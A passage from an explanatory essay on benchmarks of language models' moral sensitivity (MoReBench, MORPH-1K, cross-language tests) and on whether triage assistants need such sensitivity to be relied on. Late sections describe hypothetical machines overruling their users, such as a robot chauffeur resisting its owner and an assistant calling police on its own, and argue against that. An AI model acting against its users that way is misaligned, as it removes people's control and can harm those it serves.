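The last row matters most for ordinary users, who ask chatbots for advice rather than a verdict from a fixed list. When the models could answer freely, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. A test with fixed labels may therefore be a poor measure of how severely a model judges people in conversation.

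Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody were the least stable, which suggests that much of the instability comes from close cases. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

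### Grading the reasoning

Two careful people can reach different verdicts in a close case, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades models' reasoning rather than their verdicts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. The largest group, about 39% of the criteria, concerns identifying the relevant considerations. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for critically important to −3 for critically detrimental. A language model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets, and the weights determine its score.

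Using one model to mark another is less circular than it may seem, because people decided what good reasoning should contain and the judge model only checks for it. Its decisions matched those of human graders reasonably well, though far from perfectly, scoring 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches.

The experts also tested the criteria by writing their own answers. Good answers that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the grading doesn't seem to favour one conclusion. A good answer of about 500 words can also score well below 1, so a model that scores 0.5 has not necessarily reasoned badly.

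Chiu and colleagues found gaps in the moral reasoning of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did, so a company can't assume that the best programming model is also the best at moral reasoning. However, the dilemmas average only 195 words and mostly spell out the conflict, so even the criteria on identifying considerations don't test whether a model would find a relevant fact in a crowded inbox.

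### MORPH-1K, step by step

Expert criteria are expensive, and people increasingly use AI to answer online surveys. Kilov and colleagues (2026) designed their benchmark, MORPH-1K, to need neither human comparisons nor a model as judge. It checks for consistency. If adding noise to a case leaves its moral content unchanged, a sensitive model should list the same relevant features with and without the noise.

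1. **Write the cases.** GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short stories, and the team selected 1,000. The stories cover 50 combinations of moral concerns in four settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.
2. **Add noise.** The team used three kinds: one of Shaw's 30 texts before the story, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chatbot conversation before it.
3. **Collect the features.** Eight models listed everything morally relevant in the clean and noisy versions. Each model answered three times per version, and the team merged the three lists.
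4. **Compare the lists.** A separate program turned the features into strings of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. The team matched each feature in one list with its closest counterpart in the other and averaged the results.
5. **Set a floor.** The team made the same comparison between 500 pairs of unrelated stories, to find out how similar a model's lists are when the moral content differs.

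For lists $A$ and $B$, the similarity in step 4 is

$$\text{sim}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b)$$

where $\cos(a,b)$ is 1 if the program represents two features identically. The team calculated it in both directions, because the lists often differed in length.

| Model | Clean against noisy version | Floor: unrelated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.60 |
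| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.853 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.853 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.850 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.849 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.58 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.824 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.803 | 0.63 |

All eight models stayed well above their floors with every kind of noise, which is the main reason for the team's optimism. The noise did affect the models' responses, since it changed the number of features that most of them listed. The measure can also detect at least a severe failure, since a very small model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to the floor or below it in several conditions. Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise mostly affects how models divide up and word their lists, while the moral content stays much the same.

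### Why the floor is a low bar

Staying above the floor shows only that a model's two lists for one story are more alike than its lists for two unrelated stories. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model could achieve perfect consistency by giving the same generic answer every time, such as "harm, fairness, duty, respect". That model wouldn't stay above the floor, because its lists for unrelated stories would match as closely as its clean and noisy lists for one story. But a model could stay above it by adding the topic to a generic answer, such as "duty to relatives" for a family story and "duty to customers" for one about a shop.

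A model that misses the same consideration with and without noise would also get a high score. In the hotel case, for example, it could list "fair distribution of shifts" and "Omar's need for cover" both times but leave out Lena's privacy. The test assumes that models do well on the clean stories. Kilov and colleagues base this assumption on earlier research, mostly on older models, and did not themselves check the models' lists for the clean stories.

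Averaging also hides single omissions. Suppose each of the ten features in a clean list has a counterpart in the noisy list with a similarity of 0.87. If the noise makes the model drop one feature, and the closest remaining item has a similarity of 0.60, the average falls to 0.843. That drop is no larger than the usual variation between stories, even if the missing feature was the only one that mattered to Lena.

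The test would be much more informative with a ceiling as well as a floor. The ceiling would be the similarity between two sets of answers to the same clean story, which would differ a little in wording even without noise. Kilov and colleagues don't report a ceiling, although they could have estimated one roughly from the three clean answers they collected per story. Their published results are compatible with a ceiling of 0.87 or 0.98. If it were 0.87, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.855 would be 94% of the way from floor to ceiling, so the noise would hardly have mattered. If it were 0.98, the score would be only about two-thirds of the way.

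### Why similar noise led to opposite conclusions

The two teams disagree in large part because they counted different things as failures. Shaw and colleagues measured any movement away from the model's original answer, while Kilov and colleagues tested whether the answer stayed closer to the original than an answer about something unrelated would be. A moderate effect therefore counts as instability on the first measure and as stability on the second. Milder distractors can't explain the disagreement, because MORPH-1K reused Shaw's texts.

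The two teams also gave the models different tasks. A model can list the same considerations with and without distractors but weigh them differently and so reach a different verdict. Shaw and colleagues found some evidence of this in their tests on Reddit posts. The distractors changed the probabilities of the verdicts, but the moral values that the models mentioned in their explanations did not vary significantly. Both teams could therefore be right about what they measured.

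Seven of the eight models in MORPH-1K were also probably much larger than Shaw's small ones, and all eight reasoned at length before answering. Indirect evidence suggests that both size and reasoning help. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models with public opinion on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each tenfold increase in size brought the models about 21% closer to people's preferences, and the larger models differed less from one another. Extended reasoning helped too, especially in smaller models. But a model that agrees with the public about car crashes may still be easily distracted, and Shaw and colleagues found only a weak link between size and distraction, with exceptions.

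The contrast with *Discerning What Matters* has a simpler explanation. For that study, GPT-4o removed the loaded language, while for MORPH-1K, GPT-5.4 was told to add details without changing the existing wording. In one MORPH-1K story, Anika wants a paid agency to take over the care of elderly relatives, which her family has always divided among themselves at New Year. The clean version already states that the custom pushes the same women into unpaid work, and it ends with the question of whether loyalty can mean changing inherited roles. The noisy version adds a ticking clock and creaking chairs but keeps all of those sentences. The MORPH-1K team had also favoured stories that expressed their moral themes most clearly. So MORPH-1K tests whether clutter distracts a model from clearly marked features, while the earlier study tested whether a model could find unmarked ones.

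Some of the noise is arguably relevant. The noisy version adds that Anika works as a nurse, which some readers would consider relevant to a dispute about caring for old people. Two experts checked 30 of the stories and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter, but they didn't check the great majority.

### Other languages and cultures

The tests by Shaw and by Kilov used only English, and a model's moral judgments can change with the language. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) translated 847 dilemmas from Reddit into Chinese and 1,048 from a Chinese collection into English. They then varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's written reasoning. Nine models completed all four combinations.

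In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. Overall, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by about 7 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5. Most models were more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese.

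These averages hide many individual changes. Neither language shifted Claude Sonnet 4's share of blaming verdicts by more than 3 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but as many as 19% of its verdicts changed between conditions. Someone who asked the model about a particular dilemma could therefore get a different answer in Chinese.

The language seems to affect how harshly models judge more than which moral concerns influence their verdicts most. The ranking of those concerns by influence stayed much the same across the four combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88. The reason harshness changes is less clear. To control the language of the reasoning, Li and colleagues told models to think as native Chinese speakers, which may have led them to play a character. The models' Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as their English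 reasoning. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Bilingual people's judgments can also shift when they consider a dilemma in a foreign language.

Some differences between cultures may be legitimate, but the language of a conversation doesn't reliably show whose norms apply. The hotel's receptionists might write to the assistant in several languages, and Lena's need for privacy doesn't depend on which one Omar uses.

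The categories researchers use can also limit what they find. Li and colleagues had to split authority into family and institutional authority, because the Reddit posts were mostly about the first and the Chinese cases mostly about the second. MORPH-1K kept a single category for both. The models in Skórski and Landowska's study did worst on loyalty and sanctity, so a respectable overall detection rate may hide large gaps in detecting the concerns that matter most to some people.

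### From text to conduct

In all these experiments, models only had to analyse, judge or advise. Kilov and colleagues (2026) warn that their results don't establish moral competence in practice. But they expect the ability to analyse cases to help, because further training could build on it.

Kilov and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research suggesting that models can discuss moral concepts without applying them consistently when making decisions. Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found a gap between the values models state and the values their actions imply.

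*MoReBench* comes a little closer to testing conduct, because in about 41% of its dilemmas the model is the one who has to act. In one, it is a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. But the model still only writes about the choice, and its answer is graded against the experts' criteria. Before letting the assistant post on the board, the hotel would learn more from reading a few hundred of its draft comments than from its score on any of these benchmarks.

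## Does a system need moral sensitivity to deserve trust?

Even a perfect test of moral sensitivity wouldn't show whether a hotel or a hospital needs a morally sensitive system. There is a short argument that it does whenever it leaves decisions to the system:

1. A system with discretion will meet cases that no rule foresaw.
2. To act acceptably in those cases, it has to notice what matters morally in them.
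3. People are justified in relying on a system only if they have good reason to expect it to act acceptably.
4. So people are justified in relying on a system with discretion only if it can notice what matters morally.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since even a simple errand can run into unexpected problems. In the 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Baier considers a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter. If the authorities have sealed the mailbox, as they did in Washington on one Inauguration Day, the parent trusts the child to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which will have to work safely in open-ended and changing surroundings.

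The second premise is weaker. A system with a cautious default, such as passing every unusual case to a person, can produce the right result without noticing what matters. Somebody else can also notice it. The third premise needs a threshold for acceptable failures, because no system (and no nurse) acts acceptably every time. People have to set that threshold and compare the system with the alternatives. So the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the model, another program or a member of staff has to notice what matters often enough.

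### Two triage assistants

Suppose a hospital's emergency department is trying out two software assistants, Alder and Birch, that read the nurse's intake notes and sort patients by how long they can safely wait. One evening the nurse writes, "Fell on stairs, wrist swollen. Husband answers all questions. Pt asked if he has to come in with her." Both assistants correctly put the woman among the patients who can wait. Only Birch adds that she may want to speak to someone alone.

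Alder sorts patients by urgency more accurately, putting 40 of every 1,000 in the wrong group, compared with 70 for Birch. It is also well calibrated, so staff can rely on its confidence figures. But ten of the 1,000 patients face a risk that is evident in their notes and unrelated to medical urgency. Alder misses all ten, while Birch flags eight of them, along with 32 patients who are in no danger.

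Alder reports 98% confidence about the wrist injury, and the injury can wait. But that figure covers only the injury, so it gives nobody a reason to reread the note.

How much this matters depends on what the nurse still does. The hospital could choose between three arrangements.

- **She assesses everyone.** She corrects half of either assistant's urgency mistakes. Without help she notices nine of the ten patients at risk, and with Birch's help all ten.
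- **She checks only the 100 patients whom the assistant flags,** and puts right whatever is wrong with them. Alder flags the patients whose urgency it is least sure about, who include 30 of its mistakes and, by chance, one patient at risk. Birch flags the 40 patients it thinks may be at risk and the 60 whose urgency it is least sure about. Together they include 35 of its mistakes.
- **Nobody reviews anything.** The assistant assigns patients to cubicles itself, and Birch gives anyone who may be at risk a cubicle alone.

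| Arrangement | Alder leaves | Birch leaves | Birch is better if missing one patient at risk is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse assesses everyone | 20 urgency mistakes, 1 patient missed | 35 mistakes, none missed | 15 urgency mistakes |
| Nurse checks flagged patients | 10 mistakes, 9 missed | 35 mistakes, 2 missed | 3.6 urgency mistakes |
| Nobody reviews | 40 mistakes, 10 missed | 70 mistakes, 2 missed | 3.75 urgency mistakes |

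When the nurse assesses everyone, Alder is almost certainly the better choice. This assumes she is attentive, and real reviewers often aren't. Without her, Birch's sensitivity matters much more, but Birch still isn't clearly the better choice, because some mistakes about urgency kill people. If the nurse checks only flagged patients, Alder becomes far safer medically, but this hardly helps the patients at risk, because Alder flags doubtful chest pains and not the woman with the wrist.

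The hospital could also run both assistants, with Alder judging urgency and Birch only looking for patients at risk. Even without a reviewer, this would leave 40 urgency mistakes and two missed patients. So a system that needs moral sensitivity can get it from a model other than its most accurate one.

### Can a machine deserve trust at all?

Some philosophers would reject the question. Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, so they can betray you. Reliance needs only predictable behaviour. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Shoppers may keep relying on the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves, although they no longer trust the people around them.

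Baier was writing about people and institutions, not AI. If her account is applied to the triage assistants, moral sensitivity is not enough for trust, because Birch is morally sensitive but has no good will towards the woman. But the account also helps explain why a system with discretion needs moral sensitivity. Baier observes that people who hand over discretion become vulnerable to harm they haven't yet noticed, and a patient whom Alder passes over never finds out about the harm.

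*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI and compares three accounts of trust. On the *rational* account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what one needs. The *affective* account requires that they act out of good will. The *normative* account requires that they act as they ought to, and that others can hold them responsible if they don't. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, which is enough for the rational account, but Ryan considers this only reliance. He borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy. In Ryan's view, current AI doesn't satisfy the other two accounts because it feels nothing towards anyone and can't bear responsibility.

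Thomas Metzinger, the member of the EU expert group who objected to the loss of its red lines, attacked the group's guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe* the week they appeared. According to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Tagesspiegel's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a later commentary on EU policy, repeats this objection but still praises the emphasis on trustworthiness. It adds that people also matter for a practical reason, because a government or company can misuse a system that is robust, reliable and largely transparent.

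Ryan and Metzinger's position conflicts with ordinary speech. Replying to critics in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) point out that people think they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who denies that this is trust has to explain why so many people are mistaken. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of decision support for childbirth, accepts the objection that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but keeps the term "trustworthy technology" by reading it as an indirect reference to the people and processes behind the technology. *Trust in Medical AI* instead distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, and argues that the two share a core of reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability.

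The hospital doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even if Ryan is right, it still has to decide which assistant it may *rely on*, and for what, and the argument for moral sensitivity was already about when reliance is justified. Good will matters between people partly because it gives some assurance about cases nobody has discussed in advance. If the hospital had strong evidence that an assistant handled such cases well, the assistant's lack of good will would be a poor reason not to use it.

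A virtue ethicist might answer that behaviour isn't enough. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that an artificial agent could behave just like a virtuous person and still be unable to act for the right reasons. That may well be true, but the woman mainly needs someone to offer her a private conversation. For her, the assistant's reasons matter mostly because they help predict what it will do for the next patient.

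Ryan's other objection has more practical force. He argues that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If the hospital advertised Birch as an assistant that looks after vulnerable patients, it could blame Birch for failing to notice one who went home. Ryan holds that developers and users remain responsible even when a system makes decisions they did not expect. One can accept this and still want the system to notice more.

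### Can reliability scores or a narrower job replace moral sensitivity?

Dorsch and Deroy, who also think that current AI can't be morally trustworthy, argued in 2024 that it doesn't need to be. In their view, trust makes up for missing knowledge. Someone might let a partner who has never cut hair cut theirs, because they know the partner will be careful. But if developers have trained a system on data with known correct answers, they can measure how well it does the task, so users don't need that kind of trust.

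Dorsch and Deroy's main example is Allegheny County's software for screening reports of child abuse. They suggest that it should show a second number beside its risk score, indicating how reliable that score is. A risk of 18 out of 20 means something different at 80% confidence than at 20%. They add that a machine with a real grasp of moral norms would be no more useful here, because that grasp wouldn't help staff tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones.

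This is convincing for medical urgency, and it is a good reason to prefer Alder when a nurse sees everyone. But a confidence figure covers only the question the system was built to answer. The hospital could use past notes to train Alder to recognise signs of domestic abuse and measure its reliability at that too, but the next unusual note might be about a man who has left his small daughter in the car. No data set has the correct answers to "What in this note matters?", because nobody can list everything that might.

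Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on data with known answers, and they consider it a bad idea to use a system in novel situations without the required training. Followed strictly, that advice would keep general language models away from intake notes, or at least limit them to judging urgency and leave the rest to the nurse. The position is consistent, but it still requires someone to notice what matters morally.

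van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, also want to avoid the need for moral machines. They separate being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its assessment to a human operator, who makes the decision. Lives depend on Corti, yet it has no moral role.

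Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or restricting their use. Lawn mowers have guards, for example, and people don't use chainsaws in day-care centres. An unpredictable program can be harmless if its setting is narrow enough, as when it plays the board game Go. They also see a contradiction in defending moral machines on the grounds that complex robots are unpredictable while promising that the public will trust them. They recommend calling such products "safe robots" and suspending sales of any that supposedly reason about ethics.

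*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies that do not always agree. Fabio Fossa's is the most relevant to triage. He argues that automating a task that requires moral agency when a person does it gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone decided to do so. Ben Byford adds that people sometimes can't react in time to take that role back, as in a self-driving car.

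With a nurse in charge, Alder is like Corti, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that it needs no moral abilities. Once Alder assigns the cubicles alone, Fossa's reply seems stronger. We would expect a nurse doing that job to notice the woman's question, and it still needs to be noticed when the nurse is gone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can answer that the hospital should then keep the nurse. That is a reasonable answer in triage, where someone usually has time to read a note, but it would be harder to give for the self-driving car.

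### What the system is for

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give an account of trustworthiness that doesn't require a machine to have feelings or motives. In their account, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. A *design function* is what the designer intended the machine to do. An *etiological function* is the useful effect that explains why things of that kind still exist, such as cutting in the case of knives.

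Simion and Kelp give the example of a cancer detector designed to crash whenever it encounters a simple tumour. It works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because cancer detectors exist to find tumours. They hold that when a system's design function conflicts with its etiological function, which explains why such systems exist, the etiological function takes priority. This also gives them a basis for deciding which properties belong on a list of principles. Credit-scoring software should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, who might understand little of a technical explanation.

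J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that this account is too generous. A video recommender might be perfectly disposed to keep people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, and compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss has ordered. They argue that moral norms govern whether and how people should use such a recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

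If triage software exists to sort patients by urgency, then by this standard the woman's question is irrelevant and Alder is more trustworthy than Birch. If it exists to look after people in the waiting room, Alder fails at part of its job. But hospitals may keep buying such software because it shortens queues. Shortening queues would then be its etiological function, and even a medically poor assistant might do well by this standard.

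The account is useful for buyers because it makes them ask what a system is trustworthy at. It is less useful to patients, who didn't choose the system's function and may reasonably assume that a hospital's system will protect them. Simion and Kelp can still say that the hospital has a moral duty not to use Alder alone. Most of the principle documents also place this kind of duty on the organisation.

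### Where the verdicts change

None of these authors discussed assistants like Alder and Birch. The table shows what their arguments seem to imply for each arrangement.

| Position | Nurse assesses everyone | Nurse checks flagged patients | Nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for moral sensitivity | Alder will do, because the nurse notices | Whatever chooses the flags has to notice | The system has to notice, so Alder alone won't do |
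| Baier | Patients can trust the nurse, who relies on the assistant | Unflagged patients depend on software without good will | The job calls for discretion, but the software can only be relied on |
| Ryan; Metzinger | Neither assistant can be trustworthy; the people using it can | The same | The same, with responsibility on the hospital and developers |
| Dorsch and Deroy | Alder, because its confidence figures help the nurse | Alder, but only for urgency | The argument no longer applies, as nobody uses the figures |
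| Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Alder, as a support tool | Doubtful, because the software now shares a moral role | Keep a person or narrow the job |
| Simion and Kelp | Alder, if the function is sorting by urgency | Birch, if the function includes finding patients at risk | Depends on the function, not on the lack of review |

The positions are much closer on the first arrangement than their wording suggests. On the last, they disagree mainly about the remedy. A hospital that has decided not to leave Alder on its own could buy software that detects more, bring back the nurse, or give the software less to do. Ryan and Metzinger object to the word "trustworthy" and its effect on responsibility, so their arguments don't favour any of these options.

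### One culture's view, and the user's own wishes

The husband in the example may only be translating. In some families it is also normal for a husband to speak for his wife, and an assistant that treats this as a warning sign may be applying one culture's view of marriage. Developers can't avoid this problem by programming in the correct moral theory because, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes, no moral theory is widely accepted.

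A morally sensitive system might also overrule the person it is supposed to serve. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner and tries to escape in her car when he becomes violent, but the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and stops the engine from starting. In another case, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and it is unclear whether a good robot would fetch it. Ryan discusses an imagined robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light even though a passenger urgently needs to get to hospital, and resists when the owner tries to take the controls.

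The breathalyser and chauffeur examples are odd evidence against moral sensitivity. Both systems override their users by following one rule and ignoring the fact that matters most, which shows that a machine can be domineering without being morally sensitive. The wine example is better evidence, because a robot that recognised the risk to the person's health might refuse and so treat an adult like a child.

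But noticing a feature is different from deciding alone to act on it. Baier makes a similar distinction about trust between people. Someone who confides in a friend trusts her to know about their affairs, not to manage them. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. Similarly, the robot could mention the person's medication once and then fetch the wine.

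The difference is large in the triage case. Birch flags 40 patients, of whom 32 are in no danger. If a nurse speaks privately with each patient, each false alarm takes her a few minutes. If Birch calls the police itself, 32 families get an undeserved police visit, and some of the eight patients who are at risk may be in more danger afterwards. Poulsen proposes giving machines only "limited moral freedom" to make ethical decisions within situations that people have defined beforehand. Susan and Michael Anderson, who otherwise defend machine ethics in the same paper, recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics.

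The distinction doesn't fully answer the worry about culture, because deciding what to notice already involves a moral view. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients come from immigrant families, and they receive 24 of the 32 false alarms. Birch would wrongly flag 12% of them, compared with 1% of everyone else. Even if the nurse were always tactful, those families would face far more questions about their marriages. The hospital can at least measure this disparity with ordinary fairness methods and ask patients from those communities which signs are worth following up.

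When nobody reviews the assistant's decisions, noticing a problem helps only if the assistant acts on it. The hospital can restrict Birch to mild, easily reversed steps, such as giving the woman a cubicle to herself. If she wants her husband with her, she can ask for him, which is much easier than asking in front of him to be alone.
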